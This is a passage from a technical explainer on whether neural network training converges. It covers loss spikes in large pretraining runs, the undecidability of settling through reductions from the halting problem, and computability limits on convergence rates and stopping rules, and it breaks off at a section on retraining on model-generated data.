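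For real networks, the fractal dimension alone doesn't give the width of the unpredictable zone. Sohl-Dickstein chose by hand which regions to magnify, and he saw fractal structure only at the border. He also notes that parts of the border must be smooth. For example, if the first layer's learning rate is tiny, only the second layer learns, and that problem has an exact solution. But he notes that the best settings are typically close to the edge of instability, so a team that tunes its learning rate aggressively is more likely to enter the unpredictable zone.

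Ordinary experiments look much more regular. *Musec* (2026) trained three small GPT models at learning rates from 0.01 to 0.8. With the Muon optimiser, the models got worse as the rate rose, and all three failed to converge at 0.8. Adding QK-Clip let only one of them converge, and its loss was much higher than with the paper's own method. A coarse sweep like this can find a safe range of rates, but it can't show how irregular the edge of that range is between two tested rates.

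### Tests before the run

A team can't sweep the learning rate of its largest model, but it can try to provoke the same failures in small ones. In 2023 Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues showed that small models trained at unusually high learning rates develop instabilities known from large models, including growing attention logits and diverging output logits. Researchers have since used this method to test remedies with less compute. Chen and colleagues, for example, trained models with 404 million weights at seven learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.3 and found that replacing AdamW with a simpler optimiser only in the output layer prevented the late failures. They caution that their findings may not fully transfer to spikes that arise at normal learning rates in larger models.

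A model can also be too small to show the problem. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) describes chemistry models whose training loss jumped and did not come back down by itself. These jumps never occurred in models with fewer than ten layers and seemed more likely in deeper ones. A much lower learning rate prevented them but slowed training and gave a higher final loss.

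Another kind of test checks the starting weights. If they are too small, differences between inputs fade as the signal passes through the layers, and if they are too large, the differences turn into noise. In either case, a deep network has little to learn from. Thurn, Jefferson and Erdmenger (2024), in *Opening the Black Box*, measured this loss of information in an untrained network:

1. For each layer, train a small helper network to reconstruct the layer's input from its output.
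2. Chain the helpers together to reconstruct the original image from any layer.
3. Find the layer beyond which the reconstructions contain no further trace of the original. Thurn and colleagues detect it with an entropy measure, which stops changing at that point.
4. If that layer comes before the end of the network, predict that the network can't be trained.

The predicted boundary of the trainable region agreed well with the boundary measured from the accuracy of 100-layer image classifiers after up to 200 passes through the data, although the researchers had chosen the threshold for "stops changing" partly to give the best match. The test took about as long as three passes of ordinary training. It can rule out bad starting weights, but it can't predict whether a particular learning rate is too high or whether the loss will spike halfway through a run that had been going well.

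Some spikes can be predicted from the training schedule alone. In the *Musec* experiments, every optimiser produced a brief spike near step 400, when the training program simultaneously raised the learning rate by 52%, doubled the batch size and widened the attention window.

### What the logs of large runs show

The most detailed public record comes from *K2-Horizon*. The K2 Team counted a spike whenever the loss exceeded its recent median by more than five times its typical fluctuation. The team saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps, and rollbacks in the table are cases where the team had to go back further than that. Spikes on discarded branches are those that a restart or rollback removed from the final model's history.

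| Model (weights) | Steps | Spikes in final history | Spikes on discarded branches | Rollbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 billion | 0.6 million | 65 | 2 | 3 |
| 3.7 billion | 1.1 million | 225 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 billion | 1.1 million | 403 | 106 | 43 |
| 32 billion | 1.1 million | 100 | 5 | 13 |
| 36 billion | 1.1 million | 30 | 3 | 5 |
| 375 billion, phase 1 | 0.21 million | 83 | 184 | 29 |
| 375 billion, phase 2 | 0.24 million | 71 | 38 | 11 |

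Model size is a poor predictor of spike counts. The 7-billion-weight model had four times as many spikes in its final history as the 32-billion-weight one. Both saw the same batches in the same order, so the data alone cannot explain the spikes. Most spikes did no lasting harm, and half of those in the largest model's first phase lasted four steps or fewer.

The learning-rate schedule helps predict when spikes will come. In the smallest model, whose learning rate decayed throughout pretraining, 91% of spikes began in the first 40% of the run. In the others, which kept the rate at its peak, the share was between 43% and 67%. The team's previous model, *K2-V2* (2025), also had a decaying rate, and the vast majority of its spikes came in the first 40%. This is only a tendency, since one of its severe spikes came later, at around step 464,000.

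Predicting an individual spike is much harder. In the largest K2-Horizon model, the length of the gradient clearly signaled a spike only in the last ten steps before it. Each standard deviation above normal multiplied the odds of a spike by 1.8 or 1.9. If one step in 1,000 normally starts a spike, the chance is still less than 4 in 1,000 when the gradient's length is two standard deviations above normal. The team suspects that even this increase in length may be part of the spike itself.

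Marin's 32-billion-weight run shows how hard it can be to act on such warnings. Unusually large weight updates always came before the loss spikes, so the team limited the size of gradients and updates and skipped updates that looked abnormal. These measures made the spikes smaller but didn't stop them. After 80,000 steps and 2.7 trillion tokens, the spikes became unavoidable. Rebuilding the optimiser's state helped for a few thousand steps, and switching to Muon only delayed the problem. The team then added QK-Norm, which normalises the queries and keys so that attention logits can't grow freely. The spikes disappeared, and the loss recovered from the change within about 10 billion tokens.

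The Marin team had left out QK-Norm because its 8-billion-weight model and a trial run with 70 billion weights had both been stable without it. Trials at ordinary settings on both a smaller and a larger model had failed to reveal the problem. Prevention seems to have worked better in the three runs described in the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), which used 10 to 17 trillion tokens each and had no loss spikes. That result isn't directly comparable with the K2 Team's counts, which include jumps lasting only one step.

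Replaying part of a run can show whether a spike will return. The largest K2-Horizon model's loss jumped from 0.9 to about 18 near step 199,555 of its first phase. The team restarted ten times from the checkpoint at step 199,500. Six attempts reached step 199,538, and five of those spiked within the next few steps. After a rollback to step 196,000, the run passed the same point without trouble, but new spikes appeared a few hundred steps later. The system restarted from the same checkpoint more than forty times at one of these spikes before a deeper rollback got the run past it. An earlier spike, at step 84,114, didn't return when the team replayed the same steps from a checkpoint about 2,100 steps before it. A second attempt from the same checkpoint therefore predicts the result of a third fairly well, but it predicts much less reliably what will happen from an earlier checkpoint.

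## Could any general method decide whether a learning process will settle?

All the forecasts so far depend on knowing something specific about a run, such as its curvature or the losses of smaller models. Given an exact description of any learning process, including its data, starting weights and update rule, a general method would determine whether the process will settle. No such method can exist for processes with unlimited memory. One exists for real computers, whose memory is limited, but for a large network it could take far longer than the age of the universe.

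### The halting problem

A program halts if it eventually stops instead of running forever. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine correctly, for every program and every input, whether that program halts on that input. Suppose such a program, H, existed. A programmer could use it to write another program, D, which takes the text of any program P and does the following:

1. D uses H to find out whether P halts when its input is P's own text.
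2. If P halts, D enters an endless loop.
3. If P doesn't halt, D stops.

Now consider what happens when D runs on its own text. If D halts, step 2 puts it in an endless loop, and if it doesn't halt, step 3 stops it. Both cases are contradictory, so H can't exist. The halting problem is therefore undecidable, meaning no single algorithm gives the right answer in every case.

Turing worked with an idealised computer, now known as a Turing machine. It has a finite list of internal states and a head that moves along an unlimited tape of symbols. At each step, the machine looks up its current state and the symbol under the head in a fixed table, which gives the symbol to write, the direction to move the head and the next state. A universal Turing machine reads a program from its tape and runs it, so it can do anything an ordinary computer can.

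Mathematicians extend Turing's result to other questions by reduction, which means translating every halting question into a case of the new question that has the same answer. For settling, take any program P and a process with one weight, w. At each update, the process runs one more step of P and flips w between 0 and 1 if P is still running, so w stops changing once P halts. Because w settles if and only if P halts, a method that could decide whether every such process settles would solve the halting problem.

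This process is hardly learning, because its update rule just contains a program. Researchers have long known that recurrent networks, which feed their own state back in as input, can simulate any Turing machine even when their weights are fixed. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) explains that these networks inherit the undecidable problems of Turing machines. For that undecidability to apply to settling, the computation has to take place in the training.

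### Gradient descent that runs a program

Welper (2020), in *Universality of Gradient Descent Neural Network Training*, built a network whose training carries out any chosen computation. The aim was to find out whether a network can always be redesigned so that it trains well. If any algorithm can find good weights for a classifier, Welper proved, then gradient descent can find the same weights in a larger network built around that classifier. The larger network contains weights that represent a Turing machine running the algorithm. Training has three stages:

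1. The first step copies the training labels into a set of weights, where the machine can read them.
2. Each further step of gradient descent carries out one step of the machine.
3. When the machine halts, the loss drops below a threshold and training stops. The network then gives the classifier's output, using the weights that the machine has written on its tape.

Some of the weights represent the machine's internal state and the symbols under its heads as a corner of a simplex (a triangle generalised to many corners). At each corner, the loss falls most steeply towards the corner for the machine's next state, and the update rule moves the weights exactly there. Other weights hold the tape and the head positions, and squared-error terms in the loss pull each of these towards its next value. Each term is a parabola, so a learning rate of one over its curvature reaches the minimum in a single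 step.

Welper gives two versions. In the first, the loss falls at every step, but only because the designer has already run the machine from every possible configuration and set the loss according to the number of steps left. This version also needs a corner for every possible content of the tape, so a machine with ten internal states and two tapes of 100 cells needs layers about 10⁶⁵ neurons wide. The second version needs a width of only about 440, plus some neurons for the data, and the designer doesn't have to run the machine first, but the loss doesn't fall steadily. With one suitable choice of constants, including a constant c that keeps the loss positive, the loss stays between c and c + 6,406 while the machine runs and ends at least 1,594 below c when it halts.

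The theorem assumes that the machine halts on every input and that its tape has a known, finite length. Dropping both assumptions goes beyond what Welper proved, but the smaller version makes it possible:

1. Choose a universal machine, which may run forever, and give it an unlimited tape. Welper notes that the construction allows this in principle, with infinitely many weights. Only finitely many of them have changed after any number of steps, so a computer can still calculate each update.
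2. The proof that a training step matches a machine step looks at only one step at a time, so it holds for as long as the machine runs.
3. During that time, the loss never falls below c. It drops below the stopping threshold only if the machine halts.
4. The heads move at every step, so some weights keep changing until then.

Training therefore stops if and only if the machine halts, and no algorithm can decide in every case whether the machine will halt. The training data can contain the program, because the machine reads the data from its tape.

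The result depends on infinitely many weights, a hand-built loss, exact starting values, and operations that block the gradient in parts of the network. It shows that gradient descent can lead to undecidable questions, but not that training an ordinary network does.

### Learning in games

Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras (2022), in *No-Regret Learning in Games is Turing Complete*, found undecidable questions in a much more standard learning rule. In the games they studied, a player mixes several strategies, and a matrix A gives the payoff of each strategy against each other one. If xᵢ is the share of strategy i in the mix, replicator dynamics changes it by

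dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ((Ax)ᵢ − x·Ax)

Here (Ax)ᵢ is the strategy's payoff against the current mix and x·Ax is the average payoff, so strategies that earn more than average gain share. The shares don't always settle, and in rock–paper–scissors they circle the equal mix forever. At a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone. According to *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics* (2024), Hart and Mas-Colell proved that no learning rule of a broad class, in which players don't use each other's payoffs, reaches a Nash equilibrium in every game from every start. Convergence therefore can't be assumed in a particular game.

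The proof starts from a system of polynomial equations, constructed by Robert Cardona and colleagues in 2021, that describes motion on a 17-dimensional sphere and simulates a universal Turing machine. Each input to the machine corresponds to a starting point, and each output corresponds to a region that the trajectory from that point enters if and only if the machine halts with that output. Andrade and colleagues extended the equations to the surrounding space, shifted them so that all the variables stay positive, and converted them into the replicator dynamics of a larger game, using an exact embedding from their earlier paper, *Learning in Matrix Games can be Arbitrarily Complex* (2021). The game needs at most about 10¹⁷ strategies, a bound they consider loose.

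There is a single fixed game for which no algorithm can decide, for every starting mix of strategies and every region, whether learning will ever reach that region. This is because the starting mix can encode the program.

Andrade and colleagues conclude that convergence to an equilibrium is also undecidable because it is a special case of reaching a region. This conclusion needs further argument, since special cases of an undecidable problem can be decidable, and the proof doesn't show that the regions it uses lie near equilibria. Reaching a region also differs from converging, because the process can leave the region again.

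The theorem applies to continuous time, whereas a computer learns in steps. The corresponding step-by-step rule, multiplicative weights, multiplies each strategy's share by a factor that grows with its payoff and then rescales the shares. The researchers' bound on the gap between the two rules grows exponentially with time. For any fixed number of machine steps, a small enough learning rate keeps the gap from disrupting the simulation, but nobody can choose such a rate for a machine whose running time is unknown. The researchers left open whether multiplicative weights can simulate every Turing machine, and the question still seems to be open. The continuous result doesn't settle it, since step-by-step rules with the same continuous limit can behave differently.

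### Why settling is harder to decide than halting

If a program halts, anyone who waits long enough will see it happen, but waiting never confirms that a process has settled, because it may still change later. Suppose a program lists the elements of a set, possibly forever, and let f(n) be the number of different elements it has listed by step n. Then f is eventually constant exactly when the set is finite. For example, the set might contain all pairs of primes that differ by two. There are eight such pairs below 100, and nobody knows whether the count ever stops growing.

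The arithmetical hierarchy classifies questions by how often "there is" and "for every" alternate in front of a condition that a computer can check:

| Question | Form | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Does a program halt? | There is a step n at which it has halted | Σ₁ |
| Does f settle? | There is a step N such that, for every n > N, f(n) = f(N) | Σ₂ |
| Does a sequence of fractions q converge? | For every ε > 0 there is an N such that, for every m, n > N, \|qₘ − qₙ\| < ε | Π₃ |

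The question of whether a loss eventually stays below 0.1 forever has the same form as the question about f. If we instead ask whether the weights approach a single point, without giving a tolerance, the question has the form in the last row.

A question's form shows only how hard it can be at most. To see that settling really is harder than halting, imagine a device that answers every halting question about ordinary programs. Turing's argument also works for programs that use the device, so none of them can decide, in every case, whether a program that uses the device halts. But a method for deciding settling could do this. Let Q be a program that uses the device. An ordinary computer can imitate Q in stages:

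1. At stage n, run Q for up to n steps from the beginning.
2. Whenever Q asks the device whether some program halts, run that program for n steps. If it is still running, guess that it never halts.
3. Add one to a counter if Q has not halted within n steps, or if the guesses differ from those of the previous stage.

If Q halts when it uses the real device, all the guesses it depends on are eventually right, and the counter stops. If Q doesn't halt, an imitation can halt only because of a wrong guess. Later stages correct every wrong guess, so the counter keeps rising. The counter therefore settles exactly when Q halts, and even the device can't decide in general whether Q halts.

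Deciding convergence is harder still, because it can depend on whether infinitely many counters settle. Given a list of such counters, we can define a number that at each step is the sum of 1/4ᵏ over every k whose counter is odd. If every counter settles, the number converges. Otherwise, the first counter that doesn't settle keeps shifting the sum by 1/4ᵏ, and all the later ones together can offset at most a third of that, so the number doesn't converge.

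Some questions about trainability also belong in this hierarchy. *Complexity of Neural Network Training and ETR* (2023) proves that the training problem for networks with sine neurons is undecidable but lies no higher than Σ₃. The problem is whether suitable weights exist, not whether a training process would settle on them.

### What limited memory changes

Undecidability is a property of a class of questions, so a particular run can still be predictable. For example, gradient descent on a parabola with curvature λ settles whenever the learning rate is below 2/λ. But *Towards a Fluid computer* (2024) points out that a universal machine has individual inputs on which it either halts or runs forever, but which one can't be proved. If every machine that runs forever had a proof of that fact in some fixed, reliable set of axioms, a program could decide halting by searching through all proofs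 while running the machine. No program can decide halting, so some of these proofs must not exist.

A stronger reply is that real training runs on computers with limited memory. Networks with bounded depth or memory can't simulate every Turing machine, as *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) notes. Welper's construction needs infinitely many weights for an unlimited tape, and other constructions need numbers with infinitely many digits. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) stores a tape of zeros and ones as a single base-4 number, writing each 0 as the digit 1 and each 1 as the digit 3. The tape 101 becomes 0.313 in base 4, or 0.859375 in decimal. Each cell takes up two binary digits, so 16 binary digits hold only eight cells. *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks* (2026) describes a compact network of this type in which each reading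 from memory multiplies the error by 40, so even with 64-bit numbers the network degrades after about eight readings.

A deterministic process with finite memory must eventually return to an earlier state, and from then on it repeats itself. This gives a general method for deciding whether it settles:

1. Run two copies from the same start, with one taking two steps for every step of the other.
2. When both copies are in the same state, the process has entered a loop.
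3. Follow the loop once and check whether the loss, weights or behaviour stay in the stated band.

The state has to include everything that affects the next step, such as the optimiser's averages, the position in the data and the state of the random-number generator. The weights alone make the method hopeless for a large network. A billion 16-bit weights have 2^(16,000,000,000) possible states, a number with about 4.8 billion digits. A computer making a billion billion updates per second since the Big Bang would have made a 36-digit number of updates. Even if the run repeated after the square root of the number of states, the number of updates needed would have 2.4 billion digits. Large runs also aren't fully deterministic, as the K2 Team's repeated restarts from one checkpoint showed. It is still possible to calculate the probabilities of settling for a finite-memory process with random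 updates, but doing so would take a similarly absurd amount of computation.

Limited precision can also make a process settle when it wouldn't in exact arithmetic. The weight of the one-weight classifier, for example, grows forever in exact arithmetic. If the weight is stored in the usual 16-bit training format and starts at zero, with a learning rate of 0.1, it reaches about 2.47 after little more than 100 steps. The next update is then less than half the gap between neighbouring numbers in that format, so rounding leaves the weight unchanged at that step and every later one.

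*Computability of Classification and Deep Learning* (Boche, Fojtik and colleagues, 2025) examines whether an algorithm can find the right network, a related but different question from whether training settles. With real numbers of unlimited precision, no algorithm can learn every network exactly from examples of its outputs, even though a correct network exists. Quantising the problem, which restricts all numbers to a discrete set, removes or weakens such limits. But no algorithm can always quantise correctly, because a number can lie so close to a rounding threshold that no finite number of digits shows which side it is on.

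A fixed budget makes the question about a single run simpler still. A team can find out whether the loss will be in a band after a million steps by running them. Questions about many possible runs are harder. Bournez and colleagues considered networks only four neurons wide that take their own output as the next input, and asked whether any starting point in one region leads to another region. If the work allowed grows in proportion to the step limit, the question is NP-complete, like thousands of other search problems with no known efficient general solution. It is much harder if the limit can be exponentially larger than the problem's description, and undecidable if there is no limit. The weights in these networks are fixed, but a team that wants a guarantee for every possible set of starting weights faces a similar search.

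### When there is no shortcut

A useful forecast needs a shortcut that takes much less computation than running the whole process. One exists when the loss is quadratic in the weights, as in fitting a straight line by least squares. Chatziafratis, Roughgarden and Wang (2018), in *On the Computational Power of Online Gradient Descent*, point out that each training example then changes the weights by a fixed linear rule, which a matrix can represent. Multiplying the matrices for all the examples gives one matrix for a whole pass through the data. Squaring that matrix repeatedly gives the effect of 2, 4, 8 and more passes, so the effect of a million passes can be computed with about 40 further multiplications.

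The shortcut fails if an example changes the weights only under some conditions. With the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − ywx), an example with input x and label y has no effect once ywx exceeds 1. Chatziafratis and colleagues used this to turn training data into a program. A weight of +1 stands for true, −1 for false and 0 for a bit not yet set. With a learning rate of 1, two examples erase a bit:

1. An example with x = −2 and y = 1 leaves a weight of −1 unchanged but moves a weight of +1 to −1.
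2. An example with x = 1 and y = 1 then moves the weight from −1 to 0.

Other sequences of examples copy bits and combine them with the logical operation NAND, which is enough to build any circuit. Going through the data again in the same order applies the circuit to its own output. Deciding whether a given weight ever becomes positive is then PSPACE-hard, or at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. Rewiring the circuit can make it equally hard to decide whether a complete pass ever leaves the weights unchanged. The researchers prove similar results for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE-hard problems have no efficient general solution, but nobody has proved it.

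A process that is certain to settle may still have no shortcut to its final state. The k-means method sorts data points into k groups by assigning each point to the nearest of k centres, moving each centre to the average of its points, and repeating. Every round lowers the total squared distance from points to their centres until nothing changes, and there are only finitely many ways to group the points, so the method always stops. Roughgarden and Wang (2016) proved in *The Complexity of the k-means Method* that finding the final centres is PSPACE-hard. Unless PSPACE problems can be solved quickly, no method can find the same centres much faster than running k-means in every case.

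These worst cases are built from carefully arranged data. Roughgarden and Wang stress that k-means is extremely fast in practice, although it can take exponentially many rounds in the worst case. Earlier research showed that adding a little random noise to any data set makes the expected running time polynomial in the size of the data and the inverse of the noise level.

The difficulty of a forecast also depends on how much detail it needs. *The Complexity of Gradient Descent* proved that even finding any point where gradient descent would stop is hard in the worst case, and finding the particular point that a run reaches can be harder. But in one of the constructions by Chatziafratis and colleagues, a general theorem guarantees that the weights end up close to one known kind of solution, the one with the lowest regularised loss on the data. The weights' small remaining movements still carry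 out the PSPACE-hard computation. A team that only needs to know roughly where such a run will end can therefore rely on the theorem, but predicting the exact weights may take as long as the run itself.

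## If a process is certain to settle, can the time be computed?

A proof can guarantee that a process converges even when no program can compute how long that takes. The k-means method avoids this problem because it comes to a complete stop, so anyone can find the time by running it. Many other processes approach a limit without reaching it. For these, a team needs a rate of convergence, which is a function that gives, for each tolerance, a step after which the process stays within that tolerance of its limit.

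### A falling loss with no computable finishing time

In 1949 the logician Ernst Specker constructed a sequence of fractions that rises towards a limit but has no computable rate of convergence. Turned upside down, it becomes a falling loss:

1. Number all the programs that need no input 1, 2, 3 and so on.
2. At step n, run each of the first n programs for n steps.
3. Start from 1 and subtract 1/2ᵏ for every program k that has halted. The result is the loss Lₙ.

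Computing each value of the loss takes a finite amount of work. The loss never rises, because a program that has halted stays halted. The loss also can't fall below 0, because 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on add up to 1. Any sequence with these two properties converges.

Suppose a program could compute a rate of convergence. To find out whether program k halts, we could use the rate to compute a step N, no smaller than k, after which the loss stays within 1/2ᵏ⁺¹ of its limit, and then run program k for N steps. If program k were still running, it would never halt, because halting later would lower the loss by 1/2ᵏ, and the loss can fall by at most half that amount after step N. We could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so no program can compute the rate.

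A flat loss curve doesn't rule out a later drop either. Suppose program 1 halts after 5 steps, program 2 never halts, and program 3 halts after a million steps. Their combined contribution to the loss stays flat from step 5 until step 1,000,000, when it drops by 1/8.

Someone might still find the time for one particular tolerance, but no single method works for every tolerance. For a tolerance of 0.01, they would only need to know which of the first seven programs halt, because all the later ones together can lower the loss by at most 1/128. Someone who knew the final loss could find the time for any tolerance by running the process until the loss was within that tolerance of its final value. It would stay there because it never rises. So for a loss that never rises, a rate of convergence can be computed if and only if the final value can.

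Many convergence proofs for training rely on the same two facts as Specker's example, that the loss never rises and that it has a floor. A proof that uses nothing else also covers Specker's loss, so it can't be used to compute a settling time. Further information can make the time computable, as the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition does when its constant μ is known. The unknown constants in Eberle and colleagues' theorem are a milder problem than Specker's loss, for which no computable formula gives a rate. Their formula would be a computable rate with suitable constants, although nobody has a general way to find them.

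### A flat stretch by a computable step

For such a loss, we can always make a weaker prediction by computing a step before which it must go through a nearly flat stretch. Suppose the loss starts at 10 and can't go below 0, and we divide the run into windows of 1,000 steps. If the loss fell by at least 0.01 in each of the first 1,001 windows, it would fall by at least 10.01 in total, which is impossible. So it must fall by less than 0.01 in at least one of those windows, all of which fit within the first 1,001,000 steps. The loss may drop again right after that window.

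The windows can also grow, for example if the flat stretch must be as long as the whole run before it. If the first window starts at step 1,000, the windows end at steps 2,000, 4,000, 8,000 and so on. With a tolerance of 1, eleven windows are enough, so the stretch must come within about 2 million steps. With a tolerance of 0.01, the calculation again needs 1,001 windows, and the last one ends at a step number with 305 digits, which is computable but too large to be useful.

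The mathematician Terence Tao calls this property metastability. In general, it requires that for every tolerance ε and every function g there is a step n such that any two values between steps n and n + g(n) differ by less than ε. Neri and Powell (2024) explain in *A quantitative Robbins-Siegmund theorem* that a sequence has this property exactly when it converges. If it doesn't converge, changes of at least some size ε keep occurring, and no window is flat if g always makes it long enough to include the next change. But for Specker's loss, no program can compute in every case how far away the next change of a given size is, or whether there is one. Metastability therefore gives a computable step where a flat window starts, for any window length that a program can calculate, but it doesn't guarantee that the loss stays flat after that window.

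Jeremy Avigad, Ulrich Kohlenbach and other logicians have extracted such bounds from existing convergence proofs, an approach known as proof mining. Neri and Powell applied it to the Robbins–Siegmund theorem, which underlies many convergence proofs for stochastic gradient methods. Batch noise can make the loss rise at individual steps, so the theorem works with averages. In the simplest case, a quantity is never negative and its expected next value never exceeds its current one. Then at least one of the first 200(K/(pε))² or so windows has a probability below p of containing a change of ε or more, where K is an upper limit on the quantity's average starting value. For K = 10 and p = ε = 0.1, that is 200 million windows. Without noise, 101 windows would be enough. Neri and Powell also cover quantities that rise slightly on average, as long as limits on the total rise are known.

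### Which assumptions restore a full rate

Neri, Pischke and Powell (2025), in *An abstract effective convergence theorem for stochastic processes*, worked out what else a proof needs to give a finishing time. Let Xₙ measure the distance from the solution at step n, and let Vₙ measure how badly the current point fails the conditions for being a solution. Their version of the Robbins–Siegmund theorem requires

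average of Xₙ₊₁, given the run so far ≤ (1 + aₙ)Xₙ − uₙVₙ + Cₙ

Here uₙ is the step size, and aₙ and Cₙ allow for noise. The most important extra assumption is a regularity modulus, a known function that gives how small the average of Vₙ must be to guarantee a given closeness to the solution. This is a quantitative form of the assumption that there is only one solution. The step sizes must also add up to infinity at a known rate, because if their sum were finite, the process could stop before reaching the solution. The noise terms must have finite sums, with known limits on the noise still to come.

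The parabola satisfies all of this if its learning rate decays suitably. Take a curvature of 1, a noise variance of 1, a starting weight of 1 and a learning rate of 1/(n + 2) at step n. With Xₙ = θₙ², one step gives

average of θₙ₊₁² = (1 + ηₙ²)θₙ² − 2ηₙθₙ² + ηₙ²

This has the required form with Vₙ = θₙ². The theorem then shows that the average squared distance from the minimum is at most 2/(n + 2), while the exact value is 1/(n + 1). It also shows that the probability of the squared distance ever reaching ε again after step n is at most 8/(ε(n + 2)). The weight therefore has at least a 95% chance of staying within 0.1 of the minimum at every step from 16,000 onwards, a guarantee that a constant learning rate would not allow.

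Most networks have more than one solution, so a small loss doesn't imply that the weights are close to any particular minimum. At best, a team could compute a time by which the loss will be low, and even that requires something like the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition with a known μ.

### Reaching the right answer without knowing it

A learner can settle on the right answer without ever being able to confirm that it has. Suppose a hidden set contains every whole number from 0 up to some maximum, and the learner sees its members one at a time, in any order and with repeats. A good rule is to guess that the maximum is the largest number seen so far. If the list begins 3, 7, 2, 7, 5 and the true maximum is 7, the guess is right from the second number on and never changes, but the learner can't rule out that an 8 will come later.

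Hilary Putnam described procedures of this kind in 1965, and E. Mark Gold used the idea in 1967 to study how a learner could identify a language from examples, which he called identification in the limit. A procedure can solve the halting problem in this weaker sense by guessing that a program runs forever and changing the guess if the program halts. The guess changes at most once and is eventually right for every program. Specker's loss combines such guesses about all programs into a single number.

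In some problems, no learner is guaranteed to be right even eventually. A learner can identify every finite set of whole numbers, but no learner can identify all of these and also the set of all whole numbers. Suppose a learner succeeds on every finite set. A teacher can repeat 0 until the learner guesses {0}, then repeat 1 until it guesses {0, 1}, and so on. The learner must eventually make each guess, because the teacher might never move on to a new number. The full list contains every whole number, but the learner changes its guess infinitely often and so never settles on the right answer.

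### Convergent methods without a reliable stopping rule

Lee, Boche and Kutyniok (2023) prove in *Computability of Optimizers* that for some problems, an optimisation method always converges but no computable stopping rule can guarantee that its answer is good enough. One example is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, a method for finding the best way to use a noisy communication channel.

Suppose a sender has three symbols and the receiver sees either A or B. Symbol 1 always arrives as A. Symbols 2 and 3 arrive as B, except that one of them may have a fault, a tiny probability μ of arriving as A. The sender wants to choose how often to use each symbol so as to transmit as much information as possible:

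| Channel | Best share of symbol 1 | Best share of symbol 2 | Best share of symbol 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol 3 has the fault | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Symbol 2 has the fault | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| No fault | 1/2 | any split of the other half | any split of the other half |

The maximum is one bit per symbol in all three cases, but the best shares jump however small the fault is.

The algorithm starts with a share for each symbol and repeatedly increases the shares of the symbols whose outputs differ most from the average output. If it starts with equal shares and symbol 3 has a fault of one in a million, the shares are very close to 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 after one round. The information rate is then only about five millionths of a bit below its maximum. But symbol 3's share takes roughly 260,000 rounds to fall below 0.01, or about 180 million rounds if the fault is one in a billion.

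No stopping rule can work for every channel. Suppose a program could read a channel's probabilities to any number of digits and always return shares within 0.2 of a best choice. On the channel without a fault, it must stop after reading a finite number of digits, say 50. A fault of 10⁻⁶⁰ doesn't show up in those digits, so the program would give the same answer whether symbol 2 or symbol 3 had that fault. But the right share for symbol 2 is 0 in one case and 1/2 in the other, and no number is within 0.2 of both. Lee and colleagues get a stronger result by tying the size of the fault to the time at which a program halts, so that a reliable method would solve the halting problem.

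This hardly matters to a sender who cares only about the information rate, because the maximum rate is computable and very different shares come close to it. The problem also disappears if the best choice of shares is unique, since a computer can always approximate it to any guaranteed accuracy. Subtracting a small multiple of the sum of the squared shares from the information rate makes the best choice unique, but it also changes the problem slightly.

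Lee and colleagues prove a similar result for a small ReLU network with three inputs, three hidden neurons and nine adjustable weights. No program can compute the weights with the lowest loss for every data set of at least 14 examples, or even always come within a certain fixed distance of them. The proof uses the identity max(z, 0) − max(−z, 0) = z. If the three neurons' weight vectors add up to (0, 0, ε), reversing the sign of every weight changes the output by only ε times the third input. Two almost identical data sets can therefore have opposite best weights. The two networks in this example compute nearly the same function, so the theorem, which concerns the weights, leaves largely open whether a program can find a network that behaves well.

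### Trouble with a single function

These results rule out a method that works on every channel or every data set. Boche, Pohl and Poor (2025), in *Iterative optimization of multidimensional functions on Turing machines under performance guarantees*, found a related difficulty with one fixed function. For x between −1 and 1, it is

f(x, y) = (xy + 3|y|)/2

and it rises on either side of that strip. Its minima are the points with y = 0 and x between −1 and 1. The method they study minimises over x with y held fixed, then over y with x held fixed, and repeats. If y is positive, the best x is −1, and if y is negative, it is 1. A program that receives y digit by digit may see only zeros and never learn its sign. It therefore can't carry out the first step for every starting value of y, even with an allowed error of just under 1.

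With exact steps, the method would finish in at most two rounds. The function is also easy to minimise in other ways, since (0, 0) is a minimum. The obstacle is therefore the chosen method's intermediate step. A real computer stores only finitely many digits of y, so the program can read the stored number's sign and continue. The answer is then right for the stored number, but may be at the wrong end of the strip for the exact value of y.

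A second example in the paper is less convincing. Its minima form an interval whose endpoints are uncomputable numbers, and Boche and colleagues claim that the method always converges to one of those endpoints. But the method's first round sets y to exactly 0. Every x in the interval is then equally good, so the next step can choose x = 0.

### Networks that exist but cannot be computed

In 2022 Matthew Colbrook, Vegard Antun and Anders Hansen proved a result about networks that solve inverse problems, such as reconstructing an image from medical scanner measurements. They studied stable networks, where "stable" means that a small change in the input causes only a small change in the output, not that training settles.

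They constructed classes of problems for which accurate networks exist but no training algorithm can find them to the desired precision. For any whole number K above 2, some class has all of these properties at once:

- No algorithm can compute a network correct to K digits with a probability above one half, even if it makes random choices.
- An algorithm can reach K − 1 digits, but any algorithm that does so needs arbitrarily large amounts of training data.
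- An algorithm can reach K − 2 digits with a limited amount of data, and the limit can be set in advance to any size.

For K = 3, it is possible to get two correct digits but not three, so proving that a good network exists may be little help to someone who wants to train it. The three researchers built these classes to show where the limit can lie, and ordinary imaging problems may be easier. They also gave conditions under which an algorithm can compute a stable and accurate network, and designed a family of such networks whose depth only needs to grow in proportion to the number of correct digits.

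## Do models settle when they are retrained on data they helped to produce?

Even if every training run finishes on time, the larger process can keep changing, because each model can alter the data used to train the next one. When a bank's model predicts a high risk of default, the bank charges the applicant more interest, which makes default more likely, and the bank later retrains the model on the outcome. Text from language models ends up on the web, where developers collect data for new models. Whether such a loop settles depends mainly on how strongly the model affects the data and how much of the original data the developers keep.

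### A fixed point is not always the best model

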